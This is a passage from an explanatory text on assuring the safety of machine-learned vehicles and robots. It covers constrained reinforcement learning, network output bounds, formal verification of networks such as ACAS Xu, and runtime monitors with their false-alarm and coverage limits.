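| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined method | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method had the fewest failures in the hardest scenes, 38% fewer than the better form of imitation. Over all scenes it did slightly worse than that form, and it covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. The simulator replayed the recorded movements of other road users, who could not react to the model. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined method's failures, and in 15 of them a replayed road user ran into the car.

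With this kind of penalty, developers have to guess its weight. If it is too low, the van takes risks, and if it is too high, the van stays in the depot. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a limit. The developers look for the policy π, the rule by which the model chooses its actions, that solves

maximise J_r(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

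At each time step t, the machine is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, and receives a reward r and a cost c. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over many runs, and d is the limit on the average total cost.

To solve this, developers usually turn the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

Suppose d = 0.01 and the van can follow either a fast policy with reward 10 and cost 0.05 or a slow one with reward 9 and cost 0.005. At λ = 10 the fast policy scores 10 − 10 × 0.04 = 9.6 and the slow one 9 + 10 × 0.005 = 9.05, so training favours the fast one. But its cost is above the limit, so the algorithm raises λ. At λ = 30 the scores are 8.8 and 9.15, so training favours the slow policy. Its cost is below the limit, so λ begins to fall. λ can keep rising and falling in this way for a long time.

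The limit applies only to the average cost, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and touching a kerb has a cost of 0.01. A policy that crashes on 1% of its trips then has the same average cost, 0.01, as one that touches a kerb once on every trip and never crashes. Both satisfy d = 0.01, so the algorithm will pick whichever earns more reward. In a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, the first policy would lead to ten crashes a day.

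Engineers can give crashes their own cost function, with a much lower limit. The van's failure budget would allow one failure in a million encounters. But if the real rate is ten times that and each round of training simulates 10,000 encounters, about nine rounds in ten will contain no crash, and the model can learn nothing about crashes from them.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained learning to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. A simulated household robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. Violations included colliding in a narrow corner and touching a hot stove. The paper compared its method with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning only to improve task success, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a penalty from the reward. The table gives the average number of violations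 per run, with the success rate in brackets.

| Training method | Find an object | Pick it up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 12.4 (82.2%) | 7.1 (91.2%) | 43.4 (60.5%) |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 4.8 (75.0%) | 7.5 (91.8%) | 18.2 (45.0%) |
| Constrained learning | 1.9 (86.5%) | 0.4 (92.8%) | 8.1 (63.7%) |

The total safety cost across the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. The average success rate rose from 78% to 81%, so the robot did not become safer by completing fewer tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robot impossible tasks, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe's.

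The robot still averaged eight violations per run on the hardest task. The researchers set the limit d at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an unsafe baseline, rather than by judging how much harm was tolerable. A knife knocked off a table also counted the same as a bump against a wall. When the researchers changed the colours in the simulated rooms, the cost of picking up an object rose from 0.37 to 1.82. The choice of scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. After training in simple single rooms without the deliberate hazards, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. The researchers also ran the pick-up task on a physical robot and published videos, but no failure rates. A separate model converted that robot's camera images into object positions, so the demonstration did not fully test the original model's vision.

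Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to prevent safe moments from offsetting unsafe ones, as they can when safety is averaged. They define a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and train a second network to estimate the worst margin the robot will reach from its current state. If the robot passes a person with margins of 2.0, 0.5, −0.1 and 1.5 m, only the −0.1 m counts. Training optimizes only for the task while the estimate is clearly positive, and only for returning to safety otherwise.

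Tayal and Nambi's method had lower safety costs than SafeVLA on all five simulated benchmarks. They report an average reduction of 57%, but their published costs give 55% when added up and 47% if each benchmark counts equally. Their success rate is stricter than SafeVLA's because it includes only runs without any violation. It ranged from 32% to 68%, so even on the best benchmark the robot failed or broke a safety rule in about a third of its runs.

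The second network takes the worst value over time, but it still averages over the random outcomes of an action. If an action leads to a margin of 1 in 99% of cases and −5 in the other 1%, the average is 0.94, and the network can rate the action as safe. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that their method has to explore states close to danger, which is difficult where unsafe events are very rare, and that they have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

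Most of this work takes place in simulators because a model that learns by trial and error has to make errors. *SafeDojo* (2026) criticises conventional constrained methods for unsafe exploration and for needing a large amount of experience. It proposes letting the robot practise inside a learned model that predicts video of what would happen next. This protects people during training, but the training will omit any danger that the video model fails to predict.

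### Limits built into the network

*VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning usually leaves safety as a soft objective, with nothing to enforce a boundary once the robot is at work. For some boundaries, the structure of the network can do this. The usual tool is the function tanh, whose value always lies between −1 and 1. If z is the raw output of the van's network, the engineers can define the acceleration command as

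a = −2 + 4 × tanh(z).

The command stays between −6 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s² for any value of z. This bound holds for every image, including those unlike anything in the training data, and doesn't need to be tested.

A fixed range is not always enough. The van has to follow a curve with a radius of about 8 m to turn a corner at 5 m/s. The same curve at 15 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of 15² / 8 ≈ 28 m/s², and the van would skid or roll over long before reaching that. So the engineers make the range depend on the speed v. If they set the curvature (1 divided by the radius) to (3 / v²) × tanh(z), the sideways acceleration cannot exceed 3 m/s². The smallest radius is then 8.3 m at 5 m/s and 75 m at 15 m/s.

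They can also fix the direction in which an output changes with an input. Suppose a small network calculates braking force from how near an obstacle is and how fast the van is approaching it. If all the network's weights are zero or positive and its activation functions never decrease, a nearer obstacle can never lead to weaker braking at the same approach speed. This guarantee applies only once the distance has been measured, so it does not help if the detector misses the child.

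A command within the permitted range can still be wrong for the situation, such as accelerating at 2 m/s² in front of a crossing rather than on an empty road. Lu and colleagues used tanh to bound the outputs of the models they trained with reinforcement learning. The model trained without imitation still often used values at the ends of the range, which made it swerve and accelerate abruptly. To rule out a command because of where a child is standing, engineers need a filter that checks the command against the surroundings while the vehicle drives.

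A limit can also create a hazard, as Uber's limits on braking did in Tempe. Engineers who end the range at −6 m/s² need to know that the van will never have to brake harder.

### Failures that survive a held-out test

Every guardrail at this stage except structural limits depends on data, and so does the held-out test. If a company starts renting electric scooters in the van's town after the recordings end, neither the training data nor the held-out data will include people riding them, so the test score won't reflect how well the detector handles scooter riders.

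Misleading cues go undetected for a similar reason. Suppose the fleet recorded children mostly on school mornings, next to a crossing guard in a yellow vest. According to the National Academies, networks learn only those aspects of an image that the training task requires. If the vest is enough to find the group, the network may not learn the shape of a child. It would then do well on the held-out recordings, which come from the same mornings, but miss children on Saturdays, when the guard is absent. Engineers can check for this by testing on weekend recordings or on images with the vest erased, but they have to suspect the vest first.

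Held-out data can contain rare failures that don't show in the overall miss rate. Suppose the van's detector is tested on 100,000 encounters with people and is allowed to miss 1 in 1,000, or 100 in total. It misses 80 and passes. But 50 of the encounters were with half-hidden children in low sun, and the detector missed 30 of them, or 60%. A separate requirement for this group would expose the problem, provided someone had thought of the group and labelled it. The test would also need many more examples of the group, because even if the detector had found all 50 children, its true miss rate for such children could still be as high as 6%, or 60 times the permitted rate.

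## Proving properties of the trained network

A held-out test shows how a network behaves on the test examples. Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has recorded. Engineers supply the trained network, the set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. A program called a verifier then searches the set for an input that breaks the condition. It either proves that none exists, returns one as a counterexample, or runs out of time.

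For the van's small braking network, the engineers might ask for a proof that it brakes at 5.5 m/s² or more whenever the distance is at most 26 m and the speed is between 14 and 15 m/s. The verifier cannot test every combination of distance and speed in this range because there are infinitely many.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Take a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and the output

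y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The task is to prove that y is never negative.

Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and upper bound at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that y is never negative. It doesn't reveal a fault either, because interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately even though they share the same inputs. For y to be −1, x₁ would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

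Verifiers get tighter results by bounding each ReLU with a straight line that still contains the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1) / 2. With z = x₁ − x₂, this gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2.

The right-hand side is at least −1/2, which is better than −1 but still not enough. Carrying bounds through a network layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation.

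The line is a poor fit because the ReLU bends at 0, so the verifier splits the problem at the bend:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is not negative.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU gives x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is not negative either.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so the proof is complete. In this procedure, called branch-and-bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, drops each branch that the new bounds settle, and splits the others again.

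Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In their experiments, however, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle all the others.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

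Katz and colleagues tried their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 GB. That size was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so they replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

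Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these six. The times are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex found an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
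| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

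The counterexample in the last row was a real error, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers intended to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away, so the property was too strict.

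Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all ten properties this July, with a limit of 116 seconds for each network and property. Many checks now take about two seconds, though the tools ran on newer hardware.

However, none of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because each covers only a single run of a network. During an encounter, a network runs once every second while both aircraft keep moving. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop of networks and aircraft by working backwards from the collisions.

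They began with every situation in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (152 m) apart, and divided these into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier positions and kept only the ones from which the system would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated these steps until no earlier positions remained or they reached an ordinary starting position, with the aircraft more than 18.5 km apart. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks, to keep the number of runs finite. They then replayed any collision they found on the original system, without rounding.

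The search usually found a near-collision in the original system in less than a minute. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed, so the cause could not be sensor error, a slow response or a change in the other aircraft's course or speed. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but are very different numbers as network inputs.

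Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. In 150 million simulations of encounters with shrinking vertical separation, Bak and Tran found only about seven collisions, all with the system's own aircraft flying slower than 105 m/s. The backward search found a collision at 294 m/s.

A safety proof succeeded when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 305 and 366 m/s. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But it applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

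This is consistent with the proofs from 2017. Reluplex proved that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in the stated situations with another aircraft straight ahead and approaching, but that property isn't enough to keep the aircraft apart.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 consisted of 3,373 checks, each with its own network, property and time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the checks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

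| Task | Parameters in the network | Time limit per check | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images in 10 classes, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
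| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% depends on the choice of tasks, so it is not the chance that an engineer's own property can be settled. Nearly a third of the checks come from the sentence task, which uses tiny networks, and without those checks the share falls to 91%. The people who propose the tasks also decide how hard to make them. For the 100-class image task, they left out images for which an older method could already prove the property.

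A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allow changes to only a few pixels of one photograph. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks, which are the closest in the table to what the van needs. In 36 of the 45 checks on these networks, the winning tool found a small alteration to the picture of a sign that changed the network's answer.

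The competition also included a simplified object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. It was tested on 72 properties, each of which holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the object after any small change to one particular image. The winner proved 66 of them. The van's camera image has about 770 times as many pixels as the images in the competition.

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. One tool had 955, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Two others had 94 and 58, and the winner had one. The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so it does not show how often a tool reported a false property as proved, which would be the most dangerous error.

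Such errors are also hard to find because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, compared with the winner's 123. This may be a real achievement, but the task's designers had removed most of the images with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose a faulty verifier. Some tasks avoid this problem because their designers know the right answers in advance. One of them contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and both the winner and another leading tool lost points on it.

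Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 checks, and none of its answers were counted as wrong. For safety work, it would be better if engineers did not have to trust the verifier's code at all. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal that each tool should output a proof that a separate program can check.

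### How a machine can be unsafe despite a proof

A correct proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Suppose engineers prove that the van brakes fully whenever an obstacle is 26.25 m away or less, which is the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. On a wet road, the van brakes at 4.5 m/s² and needs 32.5 m. It still satisfies the proven property, but it hits a person standing 26.25 m away at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h).

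For the pedestrian detector, the engineers want the property "if a pedestrian is present, the network reports one". They cannot state it formally because nobody has defined "a pedestrian is present" in terms of 6.2 million colour values.

They usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image labelled by a person and prove that the network's answer stays the same if each colour value changes only slightly. For one of the competition's tasks, developers had trained a network to make such proofs easier, using small images in ten classes. It classifies 57.19% of unaltered test images correctly. For 35.49% of the images, the winning tool could prove that the answer stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 8 of the 255 steps. This result is slightly better than that of the verifiably robust network on RobustBench, but far below what a van would need. Each proof also covers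 only one image and small changes to it, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the next child.

Researchers have tried to work around the missing definition by using a second network to generate the images. One group of networks in the competition takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, generates an image of a vehicle at that distance, and estimates the distance from the image. Engineers can state a property of such a network in metres. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 checks, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. But such a proof covers only the images the second network can generate, and there is no proof that these include everything a real camera would see.

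Proofs often cover only a very small set of inputs, because larger sets take longer to check. When Katz and colleagues made the region around one ACAS Xu input ten times wider in every direction, the time for a proof rose from 6 seconds to 4 hours. Another task in the 2026 competition concerns indoor robots whose cameras move. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 checks, but those checks covered movements on the order of only a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

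The arithmetic can also differ, because most verifiers model exact numbers while a chip rounds them. Suppose the van's computer stores the first weight of the hand-worked network as 0.99 instead of 1. The output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so a property that engineers proved for the exact network is false for the one in the van.

Verifiers also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but say this does not guarantee a sound result. The problem was still visible in a July competition that included 50 checks on adaptive cruise control. The winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so the tools must have contradicted each other on at least one check. No tool lost points on this task, because the rules don't penalize a contradiction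 when the counterexample breaks the property only after allowing for a rounding error of up to 0.0001.

### Small controllers and interfaces

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept much of this criticism. They observe that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, not pixels, and that proofs about very large models face severe problems of scale and specification. Their answer is to prove properties of the parts of the machine for which engineers can say what is correct, such as small controllers, the supervisors that can overrule an unverified model, and the interfaces between perception and the rest of the machine.

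Zheng and colleagues propose a written contract for an interface. It lists the conditions a component assumes, such as a certain sensor quality, and the requirements its output should meet when they hold. For example, a perception module should report its uncertainty along with the label "pedestrian", and report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea, but there is evidence about parts of it.

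There is strong evidence that verification works on small controllers. Besides the results for ACAS Xu, several tools settled all 62 checks on networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, built by the aerospace company Collins. The tools proved that the property held in 45 checks and found counterexamples in the other 17.

Some proofs also cover the closed loop that the 2017 properties left out. In one competition task, each controller is combined with the equations of the machine it controls, and tools must determine whether a machine that starts in a safe region always stays there. The best tools settled all 12 checks, half of them with proofs. However, these controllers have only two to six inputs, and the proofs depend on the equations. In a similar task for a small drone, a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion replaces the equations, so errors in that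 approximation can make the results wrong for the real drone.

For very small controllers, engineers may not need a verifier. If the van rounds distances to 10 cm and speeds to 0.1 m/s before passing them to the braking network, there are only about 75,000 possible inputs up to 50 m and 15 m/s. The engineers can run the network on every input using the van's own chip, which also removes the doubt about arithmetic. Bak and Tran suggest that this kind of rounding could be attractive for certification, though it makes control slightly worse. Testing every input is infeasible for camera images, which have far too many possible values.

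The interface is the weaker part of the argument. Suppose the contract requires the perception module to report every person's distance to within 2 m. The engineers then prove that the van brakes fully when the reported distance is 28.25 m or less, so on a dry road it will stop for anyone who comes into view further away than that. But the detector breaks the contract whenever it misses a person, which happens a thousand times more often than the failure budget allows. The proof rules out a mistake by the braking network, but it doesn't reduce the number of people the detector misses.

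The contract is still worth writing because it turns "the perception must be good enough" into a measurable question of how often the reported distance is wrong by more than 2 m. Engineers have to answer it by testing, which is difficult for rare cases and unfamiliar streets.

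## Detecting in operation when the model is unreliable

During a test, engineers can compare the distance that the van's detector reports with the true distance, which isn't available on the road. A runtime monitor, software that judges during operation whether the model's input or output can be relied on, therefore has to use indirect signs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that developers of other machine learning systems also often lack the correct answers, so they watch for changes in the inputs and predictions. If the monitor raises an alarm, the van may slow down, stop or switch to another system.

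### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor compares the van's situation with the ODD. Satellite positioning shows whether the van is on a mapped street, and a light sensor shows whether it is still daylight. Snow and fog are harder to detect, because the van may need a learned camera model for this. The National Academies point out that an ODD monitor relying on such a model will make errors too. The van can also fail well within its ODD, as it does with the half-hidden child.

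Other monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is. Developers can calculate the distance between the numbers that one of the network's later layers produces for an image and those it produces for the training images. Comparing pixels directly is of little use because moving the camera by a few centimetres changes most of them. Developers can also train an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs familiar images well, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar one. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists autoencoders among the methods his group evaluated on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle.

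An uncertainty estimate can come from the model itself. A classifier typically divides 100% among the possible classes, and a monitor can reject any answer below, say, 80%. But ordinary training does not ensure that these percentages are low for strange images, so a network can assign 99% to a wrong class. An ensemble needs more computation because it consists of several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. If five networks estimate the distance to a child as 24, 25, 25, 25 and 26 m, the van can probably use the answer, but it should not if they give 12, 19, 25, 33 and 48 m. However, networks trained on the same data may all miss the same child.

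Comparing different sensors avoids part of this problem. If lidar detects a solid object 20 m ahead and the camera network detects a clear road, one of them is wrong, and the van can slow down without first determining which. The comparison only helps when the two fail for different reasons.

A monitor can also check whether detections are consistent over time, since a child detected 31 m away cannot be gone a tenth of a second later. In Tempe, Uber's system kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle during the last 5.6 s before the crash. A monitor could have treated those changes as a reason to slow down, although the classification of harmless objects probably changes often too.

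### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these methods produce a score that rises when something looks wrong, and the engineers have to decide how high it may go. Conformal prediction is a common way to set the threshold. The engineers take n calibration examples, which are inputs that they kept out of training and on which the model works properly, and sort their scores. If they permit a false alarm rate of α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

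k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new input of the same kind with score s, the method promises that

P(s ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 examples and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it does not exceed the threshold. This argument does not depend on how the network works, but it only limits false alarms and does not show how many faulty inputs the monitor will catch.

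Engineers can use the same procedure to put a margin of error on an output. Here the score is the difference between the reported and the true distance to a person. If the 990th smallest of 999 differences is 2 m, the next reported distance will be within 2 m of the true distance with a probability of at least 99%. This probability applies only to people the detector reports.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally probable. Near-copies such as neighbouring video frames violate this assumption. At ten frames a second, 999 frames cover only about 100 s of driving.

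The 99% is also an average over all conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to a single failure rate because a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. Suppose the van's 2 m margin holds for 99.9% of people in ordinary light and 91% in low sun, and 10% of the calibration examples come from low sun. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 91% ≈ 99%. If half of the van's encounters in winter take place in low sun, coverage falls to 95.5%, and the reported distance is wrong by more than 2 m about 4.5 times as often as the engineers intended.

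### Why most alarms are false

When model errors are rare, even a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the model misreads 1 frame in 10,000, and the monitor flags 95% of the misread frames and 1% of the good ones. In a million frames, it flags 95 of the 100 misread frames and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. At ten frames a second, the van gets about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

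Catching 95% of the people the detector missed is also not enough for the van's failure budget. The budget allowed the second layer to miss 1 in 1,000 of those people, and this monitor would miss 50 in 1,000.

Engineers can reduce false interventions by requiring several consecutive alarms before the van intervenes. If the frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the van would have one false intervention in about 28 hours. Waiting for the third frame adds a delay of 0.2 s, during which the van travels 3 m. The monitor would also recognise a three-frame fault only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time.

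But the frames are not independent, because the puddle that causes a false alarm is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose 1% of good frames still cause an alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. False alarms then come in about 36 bursts an hour, and 81% of the bursts last for at least three frames. As a result, the van has about 29 false interventions an hour instead of one in 28 hours. Missed faults also cluster, because a monitor that misses a child in one frame will probably miss the same child in the next.

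The engineers could raise the threshold instead. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, they would have to set α to 1 in 3.6 million, and conformal prediction would need about 3.6 million calibration examples. With fewer, k would be larger than n, so there would be no score to use as the threshold. Consecutive frames would not count as separate examples.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

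Much research on runtime monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that monitors should instead detect wrong outputs.

Unfamiliar inputs and the inputs a model gets wrong can be very different. Suppose the van has 10,000 encounters with people, of which 500 look unfamiliar. Its person detector gets 40 of these wrong, along with 60 of the 9,500 familiar ones. A monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar inputs would raise 500 alarms, 460 unnecessary, and would still miss 60 of the 100 errors. In experiments on standard image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good results on unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety and did not reliably show which monitor was best at detecting errors.

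The National Academies point out that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs may miss novelty in a feature that never varied in training, because a network learns only what its training task requires. If everyone in the training images was upright, the network may have no internal measure of posture. It could then represent a person lying on the road much like a patch of wet asphalt, and the monitor would not flag the input as unusual.

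Fang, Li and colleagues proved a more general result in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In several settings, training a detector only on familiar data cannot guarantee that it comes as close as desired to the best possible detector, whatever unfamiliar data it meets later. One such setting is when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, because the best boundary then depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which the detector has not seen. They also identified conditions under which learning is possible, so the result does not rule out useful monitors for a restricted task.

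Results from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, show how much the difficulty of detection depends on how closely unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. The benchmark measures the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would achieve 50%. In the results published with version 1.5 in 2023, for networks trained on photographs in 1,000 classes, one of the stronger methods reached about 96% on clearly different images but only about 78% on unfamiliar objects that resembled the familiar ones. An electric scooter is closer to the second group. Neither percentage is a detection rate at a usable threshold, so an engineer can't use either directly in the alarm calculation.

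For robots, some developers train the monitor on failures. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) showed that the internal activations of a vision-language-action model contain information about whether a task is going well. The researchers trained a small detector on activations from successful and failed attempts, set its threshold with conformal prediction, and tested it on new tasks in simulation and on physical robots. It balanced accuracy and early warning better than the methods they compared it with. For a related problem, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues used only successful attempts in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), so they didn't have to make the robot fail. Both approaches mainly detect failure at the task, and a robot that hits someone's hand while putting a cup in the right place has still completed its task.

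### The aircraft-taxiing system

Following the centreline of a runway is much simpler than driving through a town, and several teams have studied monitors for this task. Boeing developed an experimental network called TaxiNet for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network of this kind that takes images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

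Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet without a monitor in more than 4,000 flight-simulator runs of 30 s each, in varying weather between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and pointed up to 30° away from it. The requirement was to come within 1.5 m of the line in 10 s and stay there. The aircraft did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network was responsible for the failures.

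The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 m along the runway, where a crossing runway hid the markings, the aircraft veered off completely. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and made the network's performance fluctuate. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. Retraining on more varied images raised the best version's success rate to 83% and cut its departures from the runway to 0.6%, but it still handled the crossing badly.

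These failures need different monitors. A clock is enough to exclude the early morning and a map is enough to mark the crossing, but a shadow depends on both the time of day and the cloud cover.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a 2022 paper by NASA and Boeing researchers He, Schumann and Yu, applied this approach, again in a simulator. A run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline, about eight times the distance in Boeing's requirement. Even so, at 9 am in clear weather, only about half of the runs from varied starting positions succeeded. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm.

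*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) lists more rules for the monitor, including these:

| What the monitor checks | Rule |
|---|---|
| Time | The system operates only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Starting position | The aircraft starts in a region from which simulated runs stayed within the limit |
| Network output | The estimates neither freeze for long nor jump |
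| Movement | An aircraft near one edge does not keep pointing towards it |
| Camera | The image is neither too dark, too bright nor too blurred |
| Steering | The aircraft does not oscillate from side to side |

The time limit looks too loose. According to He and Schumann, performance drops after 2 pm, when the shadow appears, but their rule lets the aircraft continue for another half hour. The network's designers had trained it only on images from 9 am.

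Their rule for dirt on the lens is more precise. They placed a black patch at different points in the simulated image and found that it usually did little harm, but could make the system fail when it was near the horizon or the front wheel. The monitor therefore reacts only to dirt in these regions, which avoids many false alarms. The system then switches to a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the critical regions depend strongly on how the network was trained, so engineers would have to find them again after an update. Neither paper reports how many failures the rules catch or how many false alarms they cause.

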